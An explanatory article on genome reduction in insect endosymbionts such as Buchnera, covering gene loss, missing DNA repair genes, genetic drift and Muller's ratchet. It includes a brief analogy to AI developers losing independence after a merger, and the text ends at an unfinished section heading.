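# Genome reduction and dependence in bacteria living inside host cells, and what they suggest about merged AI developers

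## What happens when a bacterium settles permanently inside another organism's cells?

An endosymbiont is an organism that lives inside another organism, its host, and often inside the host's cells. The best-studied endosymbionts are bacteria that live in insects. Wernegreen (2004), in *Endosymbiosis*, estimates that about 10 to 15 percent of insects get essential nutrients from such bacteria. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the usable energy in human cells, also descend from bacteria that once lived freely. Bacteria that remain in one host lineage for millions of years tend to lose most of their genes, which biologists call genome reduction, and they lose the ability to live anywhere else as a result.

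### Aphids and Buchnera

Aphids are small insects that feed on phloem sap, the fluid that carries sugar from a plant's leaves to its other parts. Animals cannot make about half of the roughly twenty amino acids found in proteins. They have to get these "essential" amino acids from food, but phloem sap contains few or none of them.

The bacterium Buchnera aphidicola takes up sugar and simple amino acids from the aphid and makes the essential amino acids that the sap lacks. *Metabolic Complementarity and Genomics of the Dual Bacterial Symbiosis of Sharpshooters* describes this exchange. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, date the start of the partnership to about 150 million years ago, when Buchnera colonised an ancestor of today's aphids. It still lives in almost all of the roughly 5,000 aphid species.

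The aphid keeps Buchnera in large, specialized cells called bacteriocytes, which form an organ-like cluster next to the ovaries, as *Developmental Origin and Evolution of Bacteriocytes in the Aphid–Buchnera Symbiosis* explains. For most of the yearly cycle, aphid females reproduce without mating, and the embryos grow inside the mother. Her bacteriocytes release some of their bacteria, which enter the young embryo through an opening at its rear end. The embryo's cells then engulf the bacteria, as Perreau, Patel and colleagues (2021) describe in *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface*. Every aphid therefore starts life with some of its mother's Buchnera.

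The endosymbiont passes from parent to offspring, usually through the mother. Biologists call this vertical transmission. Most disease germs spread by horizontal transmission, moving between unrelated hosts.

The partnership is also obligate on both sides, meaning that neither partner can survive or reproduce without the other. Buchnera does not grow outside aphids, and an aphid without Buchnera produces few young or none. Many aphids also carry optional bacteria. Kucuk, Trendle and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Mercenaries*, count nine common kinds, including Hamiltonella, which protects aphids against wasps that lay eggs in their bodies. Researchers can remove these optional bacteria from an aphid while leaving Buchnera in place, and the aphid survives. They have also grown some of these bacteria in the laboratory without aphids.

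### What the hosts gained

Sap-feeding insects as a group depend on such bacteria for their way of life. Besides aphids, the groups that Bennett and Moran count as dependent on inherited symbionts include more than 20,000 species of leafhoppers, 13,000 of planthoppers, 8,000 of scale insects and 2,500 of cicadas. In many of these lineages, the bacteria have passed from mother to young for more than 250 million years. In *Symbioses shape feeding niches and diversification across insects*, Cornwallis, van ‘t Padje and colleagues (2023) assembled data on 1,850 partnerships between insects and microbes in 402 insect families. They found that symbionts had allowed insects to specialise on phloem, blood and wood, which all have serious nutritional gaps.

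A new diet does not always lead to a large number of species. Cornwallis and colleagues found mixed effects on diversification, and Bennett and Moran describe the example of moss bugs, which acquired an obligate symbiont at about the same time as the other sap-feeders. Moss bugs stayed on mosses and a few related plants, and only about 24 species exist, while the other groups fed on flowering plants and trees that spread across the globe.

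The repeated evolution of these symbioses is stronger evidence that the bacteria matter. *Symbiont‐Derived Key Innovations Across the Diversity and Diets of Herbivorous Insects* reports that insects took up phloem feeding in three separate cases and evolved obligate symbioses in each. The bacteria belong to different groups but have converged on supplying the same missing amino acids.

Some theorists doubt that both partners gain. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) point out in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* that two lineages can become inseparable while one or both do no better than before they met, and that direct evidence of mutual gain is scarce. The insects do seem to benefit, since they gain access to a food they could not otherwise live on, but it is much less clear what Buchnera gained.

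### Mutation, selection and chance

A bacterium copies its DNA each time it divides and occasionally makes an error, called a mutation. Many mutations make no difference, some damage a gene, and a few help. In a process called purifying selection, cells with a damaged gene tend to grow more slowly or die sooner, so they leave fewer descendants and the damaged gene disappears from the population.

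Luck also affects who leaves descendants. The random part of the change in how common a gene variant is goes by the name of genetic drift. In a large population the luck of individual cells averages out; in a small one it can carry a harmful mutation to every member. A standard formula, which Lynch and colleagues use in their model, gives the probability that a new mutation will eventually take over a population of K bacteria:

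(1 − e^(−2σ)) / (1 − e^(−2σK))

σ is the advantage that the mutation confers, with a minus sign if it is harmful. A mutation that reduces a cell's reproduction by 1 percent has about a four in 100 billion chance of taking over a population of 1,000. In a population of ten, its chance is 9.1 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent for a mutation with no effect. Selection still operates in the small population, but it has little effect on mutations this mildly harmful.

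The K in such a formula is usually the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show the same strength of drift as the real one, rather than the actual number of cells. A bottleneck, or sharp fall in numbers, reduces the effective size, and Buchnera goes through one at every aphid generation. According to Mirchandani, Pepper-Tunick and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-accurate sequencing reveals an extreme transmission bottleneck in a deep-sea clam symbiosis*, about 1,800 Buchnera cells enter each aphid egg, but changes in the frequency of gene variants between generations correspond to an effective size of only 10 to 20.

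In their own study, Mirchandani and colleagues found a similar gap in a clam. They estimated an effective bottleneck of about eight bacteria, whereas microscopists had counted about 400 per egg in a related species. The estimate is rough because it comes from a statistical model of a single animal, but even the top of its range, 1 to 17, is far below the cell count. One likely reason is that the bacterial population had already narrowed inside the mother, so the cells reaching an egg are close copies of a few recent ancestors.

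Recombination, the exchange of DNA between genomes, also protects many free-living bacteria from accumulating genetic damage. If two genomes have faults in different genes, an exchange can produce a genome with neither fault. Buchnera has almost no opportunity for this because it meets only its own close relatives inside the aphid, and Wernegreen notes that long-established partners of this kind have also lost genes that recombination requires. Without recombination, damage can accumulate step by step, a process known as Muller's ratchet.

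### Selection among bacteria and among hosts

A mutation that has taken over inside one aphid still has to spread through the aphid population, where it faces a second round of selection. The first round, within-host selection, is competition among the bacteria in one host, and it favours the cells that multiply fastest. The second, between-host selection, is competition among hosts that carry different bacteria, and it favours bacteria that help their hosts leave more offspring.

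Selection among the bacteria within a host can favor different traits than selection among hosts. Bennett and Moran describe a mutant bacterium in aphids that stops making nutrients for its host and divides faster as a result. It makes up a growing share of the bacteria in that aphid and of those passed to its young. But once it has displaced the others, the aphids that carry it have fewer offspring than aphids with productive bacteria, and their family line shrinks. Biologists call such mutations selfish, though the word refers only to their effects.

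Strict vertical transmission strengthens the second kind of selection. A bacterium that cannot move to another host leaves descendants only if its host does, so harming the host also harms the bacterium's own line. Perreau and colleagues say this is why harmful bacteria often evolve into helpful ones once they spread mainly by inheritance, and why the change rarely reverses.

Mothers pass the bacteria to their offspring, but sons as a rule do not, so the bacteria's spread depends on the host's daughters and not her sons. Some strains of Wolbachia, another inherited bacterium of insects, take advantage of this by killing male offspring or turning them into females.

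Lynch and colleagues work out how strong the tie has to be. Let N be the number of hosts and K the number of bacteria in each. Let α be the gain to the host from a small increase in the bacterium's help, and β the loss that the same increase causes the bacterium in competition with its neighbours. If transmission is purely vertical, helpfulness evolves when

αN > βK

Even under strict inheritance, the bacterium evolves to exploit the host if the host population is too small. With 1,000 bacteria per host and a loss to the bacterium equal to the host's gain, the host population has to exceed 1,000. If the loss is 100 times the gain, the threshold rises to 100,000.

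Movement between hosts makes the condition much harder to meet. If each host takes in one outside bacterium per generation, the right-hand side becomes β(2N + K). A larger host population then strengthens selection on both sides, and helpfulness cannot evolve unless α is more than twice β. These results come from mathematics and simulation, and the model assumes that neither partner can live alone.

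A narrow bottleneck, in which the mother passes on only a few bacteria, protects the host against selfish ones but exposes both partners to drift. Wernegreen cites models in which selfish mutations take over more readily when the mother passes on more bacteria, because selection within the host then works more efficiently.

### How small the genomes are

Biologists measure a genome in base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, and a kilobase is a thousand base pairs. Escherichia coli, a relative of Buchnera that lives in the gut but also grows readily in a dish, has a genome of about 4,600 kilobases. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-nine newly sequenced genomes and a comprehensive genome dataset for the insect endosymbiont Buchnera*, compared 90 Buchnera genomes and found that they ranged from 395 to 671 kilobases, roughly a twelfth to a seventh the size of E. coli's.

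| Organism | Genome size in kilobases | Where it can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Escherichia coli | about 4,600 | Gut, laboratory media |
| Mycoplasma genitalium, the smallest known natural genome of a bacterium that grows outside cells | 580 | Animal hosts, rich laboratory medium |
| JCVI-syn3.0, a designed bacterium | 531 | Rich laboratory medium |
| Buchnera | 395 to 671 | Aphids only |
| Vidania, a symbiont of planthoppers | 50 to 137 | Planthoppers only |
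| Human mitochondrion | about 16.6 | Human cells only |

The designed bacterium is a useful comparison because its makers set out to find how few genes a cell needs to grow by itself. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, started from a synthetic genome of 1,079 kilobases and tried to shrink it. Their first design produced no living cell. It lacked genes that are not strictly essential but are needed for robust growth. After three rounds of design and testing, they had a working genome of 531 kilobases and 473 genes.

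JCVI-syn3.0 was the smallest known bacterium able to grow in a cell-free medium as of August 2026, according to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026). It needs a nutrient-rich medium, and its population takes about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the natural strain.

By coincidence, the average of Lu and colleagues' 90 Buchnera genomes is also 531 kilobases. Hutchison and colleagues' cell grows in a flask and Buchnera does not, so genome size alone cannot explain the loss of independence. It also matters which genes remain. Hutchison and colleagues kept the genes their cell needed to grow alone, and they checked by growing it. Buchnera lost its genes inside an aphid, where it never had to live anywhere else.

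Some symbionts have lost much more of their genomes. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* describes Vidania genomes as small as 50 kilobases, about a ninetieth the size of the E. coli genome, and mitochondria keep even less.

The case is relevant to people who study AI governance because formerly independent units merged into a larger one, and their genomes show what they lost in the merger. If several AI developers came under one authority, each might likewise lose the ability to train, test and repair its systems alone. None of the biologists named here draws this analogy. Whether it holds depends on how the bacteria lost their independence, and on whether anything similar happens in organisations.

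## Which genes do these bacteria lose, and why does DNA repair go too?

Almost every gene in Buchnera has a counterpart in E. coli, its free-living relative, so biologists can compare the two genomes to work out which genes Buchnera lost and, in some cases, roughly when. Many of the missing genes are ones a bacterium fed by its host would not need. Others are genes for DNA repair, which it would still seem to need.

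### How a gene disappears

Bacteria often start to lose a gene when the host supplies something they used to make, such as an amino acid. According to *Reductive Evolution in Bacteria* (Wixon, 2001), the genes for making that substance then no longer affect how well the bacterium grows, so purifying selection stops protecting them and a mutation eventually disables one. Without recombination to restore the gene, the bacterium is left with a pseudogene, a stretch of DNA that resembles a gene but no longer yields a working product.

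The typhus bacterium, Rickettsia prowazekii, also lives inside cells, and its metK gene is partway through this process. In the first strain sequenced, a mutation had put a stop signal in the middle of the gene. Biologists then examined eight species of Rickettsia and found mutations in metK in six, but none in the neighbouring genes.

Pseudogenes disappear because mutations in bacteria delete DNA more often than they insert it. *Tempo and mode of early gene loss in endosymbiotic bacteria from insects* (Delmotte, Rispe and colleagues, 2006) describes this deletion bias as apparently universal in bacteria. In Buchnera, a pseudogene can take 40 to 60 million years to vanish completely. A cell can also lose a larger piece of DNA in one step if the same sequence occurs twice on a chromosome, because the two copies can recombine and delete everything between them.

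Deletion can also benefit the bacterium, since a disabled gene, or pseudogene, may still use energy or produce a harmful protein. Kuo and Ochman (2010), in *The Extinction Dynamics of Bacterial Pseudogenes*, found that Salmonella, a gut bacterium, loses its newest pseudogenes faster than it would if they had no effect. Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, tested several deletions in Salmonella and found that about 25 percent improved the bacterium's fitness in at least one growth condition. In Buchnera, drift would outweigh many such small gains.

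### Losing a useful gene

Drift can remove a gene that is still useful. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* (Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual rule of thumb that selection determines what happens to a gene if the effective population size multiplied by the gene's effect on reproduction is above one. Below that, chance does. Mirchandani and colleagues quote an effective size of 10 to 20 for Buchnera's passage between aphid generations, so a gene would have to improve reproduction by about 5 to 10 percent for selection among the bacteria to keep it reliably. Selection among aphids further protects genes that the host needs.

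Repair genes are especially prone to this kind of loss. A cell that loses one grows about as well as before, and the harm comes later, when its descendants accumulate extra mutations. By then, those descendants may already have taken over the population. Delmotte and colleagues regard the loss of repair genes, and of genes that regulate other genes, as a sign that drift played an important part.

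However, drift did not remove genes at random. Delmotte and colleagues compared three Buchnera genomes with the genomes of two related endosymbionts, Wigglesworthia from tsetse flies and Blochmannia from carpenter ants. They reconstructed 1,983 genes that the free-living ancestor must have had, and asked whether the more important ones were more likely to survive.

The main measure of a gene's importance came from E. coli. Several three-letter DNA sequences, called codons, can specify the same amino acid, and the genes from which E. coli makes the most protein tend to use the codons it reads most efficiently. A score between 0 and 1 shows how closely a gene follows this preference. The endosymbionts' last common ancestor had already lost 123 of the 158 genes that scored below 0.25 (78 percent), but only 22 of the 166 that scored above 0.55 (13 percent). The sequences of the genes lost early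 also change relatively fast in free-living bacteria, which suggests that selection had never protected these genes strongly.

Across all the genes, this score correlated moderately with the tendency to be lost (−0.44). Importance to E. coli is an imperfect guide, because a gene that matters little in a gut may matter a great deal to a bacterium living in an aphid.

### What the first Buchnera genome contained

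Shigenobu and colleagues published the first complete Buchnera genome in 2000, using bacteria from the pea aphid. It has 640,681 base pairs and 583 protein-coding genes. Only four of those genes had no known counterpart in other organisms. The table follows Wixon's summary of the genome.

| Function | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids | Genes for making the essential ones | Most genes for the ones that the aphid supplies, such as glutamine |
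| Building blocks of DNA and RNA | Almost all | Few |
| Energy | Breakdown of sugar, respiration with oxygen | Fermentation, respiration without oxygen |
| Cell surface | An outer layer simpler than in many free-living bacteria | Genes for lipopolysaccharides and phospholipids |
| Transport into and out of the cell | A few transporters | Most specialised transporters |
| DNA repair | recBCD, parts of other systems | recA, other parts of the same systems |

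The missing phospholipid genes surprised biologists because phospholipids are the main material of a cell's membrane. Buchnera must take them from the aphid or make them with aphid enzymes. The shortage of transporters was also unexpected in a bacterium that exchanges so many substances with its host. Shigenobu and colleagues suggested that the remains of the flagellum, which bacteria use to swim, might transport some of these substances. Buchnera still has genes for the base of the flagellum but has lost the gene for the filament that propels the cell.

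Rickettsia also lives inside cells that contain plenty of amino acids, and it has lost nearly all of its genes for making them. The few that remain have other uses, such as making a component of the cell wall. Buchnera, by contrast, kept its genes for making the essential amino acids, most likely because of between-host selection.

Baumannia, an endosymbiont of the leafhoppers called sharpshooters, shares its host with a second bacterium, Sulcia, which appears to make most or all of the essential amino acids. According to *Metabolic Complementarity and Genomics of the Dual Bacterial Symbiosis of Sharpshooters*, Baumannia has lost most of its genes for making amino acids but uses a large part of its genome to make vitamins, which the host also needs.

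### The missing repair genes

Bacteria have several systems for repairing DNA, and each deals with a different kind of damage.

The genes recBCD and recA work together to repair DNA when both strands break. The RecBCD enzyme trims the broken ends so that a single strand sticks out. RecA proteins then line up along that strand, find the matching sequence in another copy of the chromosome and pair the two. The cell uses the intact copy as a template to rebuild the broken one. The same machinery carries out much of the recombination between genomes.

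The uvr genes cut out short stretches of damaged DNA, including damage from ultraviolet light, so that the cell can fill the gap. The SOS system switches on many repair genes when the damage is severe. Buchnera has only part of each system. Mismatch repair, which depends on the genes mutS and mutL, corrects copying errors soon after they occur.

Buchnera has recBCD but not recA, which is odd because recBCD cannot do its normal job in recombination without recA. All the insect endosymbionts in the sharpshooter comparison have kept recBCD. The sharpshooter study suggests that these genes may help start chromosome copying, which normally depends on the gene dnaA. Baumannia, Wigglesworthia and Blochmannia have all lost dnaA, so they may well need a substitute. Buchnera still has dnaA, so the explanation is less convincing for Buchnera.

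### Fast losses, then slow ones

Most of Buchnera's gene losses happened early. Delmotte and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 1,000 genes lost before today's Buchnera lineages separated. Since then, the lineages have lost about one gene every 2 to 3 million years. At that pace, the first 1,000 losses would have taken 2 to 3 billion years, many times longer than the partnership has existed.

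Genes can be lost quickly early in a partnership. In a much younger partnership, the rice weevil's endosymbiont, Sodalis pierantonius, lost 55 percent of its genes in about 28,000 years, according to an estimate reported in a review by Martínez-Cano and colleagues. It still carries 1,771 pseudogenes alongside about 2,309 working protein-coding genes, so mutations disabled many of its genes much faster than deletions removed them.

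About 18 percent of the Sodalis genome consists of insertion sequences, short pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places. They disable genes by landing in them, and recombination between identical copies can delete or rearrange whole regions of the chromosome. But a bacterium can also lose genes quickly without insertion sequences multiplying. A free-living strain of Polynucleobacter necessarius has 2,088 protein-coding genes, while a closely related strain that lives inside a single-celled organism has 1,279. Neither insertion sequences nor other mobile DNA multiplied in the second strain.

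Old endosymbionts have usually lost their mobile DNA, and their genomes have become much more stable. Buchnera strains that separated more than 50 million years ago still have their genes in almost the same order. The review by Martínez-Cano and colleagues lists evidence against biologists' early explanation, which was that the loss of recA had fixed the order by stopping recombination. Wigglesworthia and two other endosymbionts still have recA, and their gene order is just as stable. Portiera, an endosymbiont of whiteflies, has lost recA, yet its genome still rearranges.

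Rosario Gil and colleagues concluded in 2002 that gene loss in Buchnera has slowed but not stopped, because Buchnera from five aphid lineages differed in genome size (The Scientist, *small genomes are still shrinking*).

### Gene loss in the laboratory

Researchers can recreate part of the early stage of genome reduction. Nilsson and colleagues (2005) grew Salmonella under conditions resembling those of an endosymbiont, with repeated population bottlenecks and no DNA coming in from other bacteria. The bacteria lost large stretches of DNA within a short time by evolutionary standards.

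*Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* reports rates for a similar experiment with E. coli, in which two lines evolved under drift for about 5,200 generations. Line A lost 38,355 base pairs and line B lost 3,106. Per base pair per generation, these losses are 831 and 67 times the fastest rate estimated for Buchnera. A large difference is not surprising, because E. coli has many genes it can do without in a laboratory and Buchnera has few left to lose.

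One deletion in line A removed 35,590 base pairs and 42 genes. Without it, the two lines would have lost similar amounts of DNA. Most of the other deletions removed only a few base pairs.

This bears on a dispute about how Buchnera lost its genes. In 2001 Moran and Mira compared a single Buchnera genome with that of E. coli and concluded that the early losses included large blocks of neighbouring genes with unrelated functions. Such losses would point to strong drift, because selection could hardly have acted on each gene separately. Silva and colleagues argued instead that genes had decayed one by one across the genome.

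Delmotte and colleagues leaned towards the second view after they added Wigglesworthia and Blochmannia to the comparison. In one region where a Buchnera genome seemed to have lost eight neighbouring genes together, comparison with Blochmannia reduced the apparent loss to a single gene. In regions where gene order had changed, the number of apparent deletions of ten or more genes fell from 36 to 14. Most deletions now seemed to involve one to six genes.

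Delmotte and colleagues assume that the three kinds of endosymbiont descend from one ancestor that had already begun to lose genes, though they acknowledge that other studies have found signs of separate origins. If Blochmannia's ancestor entered insects separately, we can't use a gene's survival in Blochmannia to infer when Buchnera lost it. The E. coli result suggests that the small-deletion and large-deletion explanations could both be partly right, since small deletions were far more common but a single large one removed most of the DNA.

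### The domino theory

Many genes are useful only in combination with others. If a cell needs four proteins to carry phosphate across its membrane and loses the gene for one, the other three may become useless. According to the domino theory of gene loss, which Dagan and colleagues proposed in 2006, selection then stops preserving the genes for those three, and they decay too.

Buchnera from the aphid Cinara tujafilina may be an example. It lost pgi, a gene for an enzyme that converts one form of sugar into another, and can now break down only one of the two forms for energy. It also lacks two genes that handle the other form.

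Martínez-Cano, Bor and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Domino Theory of Gene Loss in Buchnera aphidicola*, looked for the pattern in 18 Buchnera genomes. They used an earlier experiment in which Babu and colleagues had disrupted pairs of E. coli genes involved in building the cell's outer layers and measured how well the bacteria grew. For each pair, the interaction is

ε = ω₁₂ − ω₁ω₂

ω₁ and ω₂ are the bacterium's growth after the loss of each gene alone, and ω₁₂ is its growth after the loss of both, with normal growth set at 1. Suppose that losing either gene reduces growth to 0.8. If the two effects are independent, losing both should reduce it to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If growth stays at 0.8, ε is +0.16, and the second loss cost nothing because the first had already broken the pathway. If growth drops to 0.3, ε is −0.34, which suggests that each gene had been making up for the absence of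 the other. The domino theory predicts that Buchnera should lose pairs with a positive ε together more often than pairs with a negative one.

Of the genes in the E. coli experiment, 102 had clear counterparts in Buchnera, and 85 of these were missing from at least one of the 18 genomes. Martínez-Cano and colleagues found 43 pairs of genes that tended to disappear from the same lineages. None of the genes were next to each other, so a single deletion could not explain the pattern. The odds of a positive rather than a negative interaction were 3.9 times as high for the pairs lost together as for other pairs (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 17.7).

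This supports the theory only weakly. The link appeared only with measurements from E. coli grown on a minimal medium, which contains few nutrients. Measurements from a rich medium showed no significant link, although the inside of a host might seem more like a rich medium. Martínez-Cano and colleagues suggest that Buchnera has so few backup pathways left that its genes interact as they do in poorly fed E. coli. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test. The method also assumes that gene interactions have stayed much the same since Buchnera and E. coli separated at least 160 million years ago.

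Martínez-Cano and colleagues add that one lost gene cannot start the process by itself, because cells that still have the gene would normally outcompete the one that lacks it. The first loss has to spread through the population, either through a population bottleneck or because it gives the cell some advantage.

### Does the loss of repair speed up further losses?

A bacterium that repairs its DNA less well accumulates more mutations, and these can disable more genes, including the repair genes it still has. The 2015 review by Martínez-Cano and colleagues sets out a simple model of this feedback. Let μ be the chance per generation that a mutation disables a gene, and let s be the resulting loss in reproduction. In a large population, the share of cells with a working copy settles at

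1 − μ/s

as long as μ is smaller than s. If μ is larger than s, the working copy disappears from the population.

Losing a gene may reduce reproduction by only one part in 100,000. If mutations disable that gene in one in a million cells each generation, 90 percent of cells will have a working copy. If the loss of a repair system makes the mutation rate ten times as high, none will. Almost none of this argument depends on living in a host, and biologists applied it to Prochlorococcus, a free-living marine bacterium. Some of its strains have small genomes and lack several repair genes. The model leaves out genetic drift, which in Buchnera would remove some genes even at a low mutation rate.

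Baumannia has kept the most complete set of repair genes of any endosymbiont in the sharpshooter comparison, and its proteins have changed more slowly than those of the others. The proteins of Wigglesworthia and Blochmannia, which lack the mismatch repair genes, have changed fastest. Blochmannia pennsylvanicus also has the kinds of mutation that biologists expect when mismatch repair is missing. Transitions, a common type of single-letter change, are 2.9 times as frequent as the alternative type in this species, compared with 1.4 times in Baumannia, and small insertions and deletions are also more common.

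The comparison covers only a few lineages, which differ in many ways besides repair. *Metabolic Complementarity and Genomics of the Dual Bacterial Symbiosis of Sharpshooters* concludes only that drift probably accounts for most of the difference between endosymbionts and free-living bacteria, and that repair may explain why some endosymbionts change faster than others.

The evidence that poor repair speeds up the loss of whole genes is weaker. Baumannia has more repair genes than some endosymbionts with larger genomes, yet its own genome has shrunk to 686 kilobases, so good repair did not prevent large losses. Blochmannia pennsylvanicus has no mismatch repair, but Delmotte and colleagues cite an estimate that it loses only about one gene every 6 million years, which is slower than Buchnera. Its relative Blochmannia floridanus loses genes about ten times as fast as B. pennsylvanicus.

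## Why do harmful mutations build up?

The genes that an endosymbiont keeps also deteriorate as they collect small errors, many of which make a protein or an RNA molecule slightly less stable or efficient. Biologists agree that endosymbiont genes change faster than those of free-living bacteria, but not on how much of the difference comes from weak selection and how much from a higher mutation rate.

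### Muller's ratchet

If bacteria never exchange DNA, every cell inherits the harmful mutations of its ancestors and sometimes adds a new one. If only a few cells carry the fewest harmful mutations, they may all die by chance or leave only offspring with an extra mutation. The other bacteria cannot rebuild the lost genome from undamaged parts, so the best cells in the population now have one more mutation than the best cells had before. They can disappear in the same way, and each such loss is one click of the ratchet. *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* (Allen, Light and colleagues, 2009) says that a new mutation could exactly reverse an old one, but that this is so unlikely that models leave it out.

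In 1978 the mathematician John Haigh worked out how many genomes the least-mutated group should contain:

n₀ = N · e^(−U/s)

N is the number of genomes in the population. U is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation, s is the fraction by which each one reduces reproduction, and n₀ is the number of genomes with the fewest mutations.

The formula describes a balance between mutation and selection. Suppose the best genomes have no harmful mutations. A share e^(−U) of their offspring will also have none, and the rest fall outside the group. The group keeps its size only if its members reproduce enough above the average to replace those losses, so average reproduction has to settle at e^(−U) times theirs. That happens when genomes carry U/s harmful mutations on average. If mutations occur at random, a share e^(−U/s) of genomes will then have none.

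If U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the average genome carries five harmful mutations, and about 0.7 percent of genomes carry none. In a population of 1,000, that is about 7 genomes, which could easily all fail to reproduce. In a population of 10 million, it is about 67,000, and chance will almost never remove them all. If the loss of repair genes doubles U to 0.2, the mutation-free group in the larger population falls to about 450 genomes. The population of 1,000 can no longer maintain such a group, because the expected number of mutation-free genomes is only 0.05.

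These values are illustrative. In lecture slides, Sniegowski (2017) put U at 0.02 for E. coli with a mutation rate 100 times normal, which implies about 0.0002 for ordinary E. coli. At that rate, and with s still at 0.02, 99 percent of genomes would have no harmful mutations. The population of 10 million may be high even for free-living bacteria. ENIGMA, a research consortium led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, predicts an effective size below 10 million for a well-mixed population of a trillion cells with a typical amount of recombination.

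Haigh's formula gives the size of the best group but not how often the ratchet clicks. *Quantifying the genomic decay paradox due to Muller's ratchet* notes that this rate is notoriously hard to calculate, partly because mutations differ in how much harm they do. Cells with a severely harmful mutation leave no descendants in the long run, so only the other cells effectively count towards N. Gordo and Charlesworth (2001), in *The speed of Muller's ratchet with background selection*, found that mildly harmful mutations can accumulate much faster as a result.

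If nothing stops the ratchet, the population may die out through what biologists call mutational meltdown. *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns* (Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger, 1993) models this for organisms that never recombine. At some point the mutations reduce reproduction so much that the population shrinks. Drift then becomes stronger, so mutations accumulate faster and the population shrinks again.

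Muller's ratchet and genetic drift are different processes that both let harmful mutations spread. The ratchet requires a population without recombination, but it can operate even in a fairly large one if the harmful mutation rate, U, is high enough. Drift can fix a mildly harmful mutation in any very small population, with or without recombination. Haigh's formula is a poor guide at Buchnera's effective size of 10 to 20, because drift largely determines what happens to such mutations at that size.

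Nancy Moran, who argued in 1996 that the ratchet was at work in endosymbionts, later acknowledged that her paper had been unclear about this. In an interview in *Revisiting Moran 1996* (Sridhar, 2019), she recalled that some population geneticists had at first objected to the paper.

### The evidence from genes

In a 1996 paper, Moran compared the gene for 16S ribosomal RNA, part of the structure that builds proteins, in endosymbionts and their free-living relatives. She used every endosymbiont sequence she could find in GenBank, a public database. The sequences came from five groups that had evolved separately, and in all five the gene had changed faster than in the free-living relatives.

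Moran also looked at genes for proteins, because a faster rate of change does not by itself show that the changes are harmful. Some mutations change a codon into another for the same amino acid, which leaves the protein unchanged. Biologists count these silent changes (dS) separately from those that alter an amino acid (dN), each relative to the number of places where such a change could occur. A higher mutation rate should increase both by about the same factor, while weaker selection should mainly increase dN, because purifying selection removes many protein-changing mutations but has little effect on silent ones.

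In Buchnera, the speed-up was concentrated in the protein-changing mutations. Moran also found that Buchnera's proteins had accumulated amino acids whose codons are rich in A and T, two of the four letters of DNA. Mutations in bacteria tend to produce these letters, so the proteins seem to have drifted where mutation pushed them. Selection for DNA rich in A and T, which Moran also considered, fits less well because it should have shown up mostly in silent changes, which don't alter the protein.

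In 1998, Lambert and Moran tested for harm more directly. A ribosomal RNA molecule works only when it folds into the right shape, and pairs of letters along the molecule hold the folds together. Lambert and Moran calculated the stability of the folded structure and found that it was lower in endosymbionts than in their free-living relatives. They did not measure how well the ribosomes worked, but random harmless changes would not be expected to weaken the structure in one lineage after another.

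In *Increased rates of sequence evolution in endosymbiotic bacteria and fungi*, Woolfit and Bromham found the same pattern in fungi that pass from mother to offspring. Fungi have genomes and repair systems different from those of bacteria, so their faster evolution suggests that the way of life is responsible, not some peculiarity of Buchnera's relatives. Moran told Sridhar that biologists had since found accelerated evolution in dozens of inherited endosymbionts, many of them with complete genome sequences.

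### Selection inside hosts and among hosts

Haigh's model has one population, but endosymbionts live in many small ones, each inside a host. In 2000, Rispe and Moran simulated selection within and among hosts. In their model, a mother passes a sample of her bacteria to each of her young, and a mutation can affect how fast the bacterium multiplies, how well the host reproduces, or both.

They found that selection inside the host could help remove mutations that harmed both partners, but also favoured selfish mutations. The number of bacteria a mother passes on affects the two kinds of mutation in opposite ways. The table shows what the formula from Lynch and colleagues' model gives for the bacteria in one line of hosts, before any selection among hosts.

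| Effect of the mutation on the bacterium's reproduction | Chance of taking over a population of 10 | Chance of taking over a population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent lower | 9.1 percent | about 4 in 100 billion |
| None | 10 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 percent higher, at the host's expense | 10.9 percent | 2.0 percent |

In the small population, the selfish mutation does only slightly better than a mutation with no effect. In the larger population, the mutation that harms the bacterium almost never spreads, but the selfish mutation does 20 times better than one with no effect. Only selection among hosts can then remove the selfish mutation.

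Harmful mutations can also build up because bacteria cannot move between hosts. O'Fallon (2008), in *Population Structure, Levels of Selection, and the Evolution of Intracellular Symbionts*, attributes the decay of endosymbionts to how their populations are divided among hosts, the loss of horizontal transmission, and possible conflicts between selection within hosts and selection between hosts. A bacterium that cannot leave its host competes only with close relatives. It may have fewer harmful mutations than the bacteria in another aphid, but its descendants can replace them only if its host's family out-reproduces the other aphid's.

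In O'Fallon's model, mutations spread faster as movement between hosts declines, and those that spread are more harmful. Below a critical amount of movement, selection cannot remove harmful mutations effectively and the bacteria should lose fitness over time. The critical amount differs from gene to gene, depending on how closely a gene's effect on the bacterium matches its effect on the host. O'Fallon suggests this may help explain why endosymbionts keep some genes and lose others.

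Together with Lynch and colleagues' result on movement between hosts, this implies that strict inheritance selects against bacteria that exploit the host, but also prevents better bacteria from replacing damaged ones in other hosts.

Symbionts that live outside their host's cells offer a rough test of isolation's effect, because they may have more chance to mix with other bacteria. The evidence is sparse and conflicting, according to *The earthworm—Verminephrobacter symbiosis*. The bacteria of certain gutless worms live outside the worms' cells and have genomes as large as those of their free-living relatives. Stinkbug symbionts also live outside cells, yet their genomes show the same reduction as Buchnera's. The stinkbug symbionts live in closed pockets that may cut them off from other bacteria almost as completely as a cell would. If so, both cases fit O'Fallon's model, in which isolation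 is the deciding factor.

### Could a higher mutation rate explain it?

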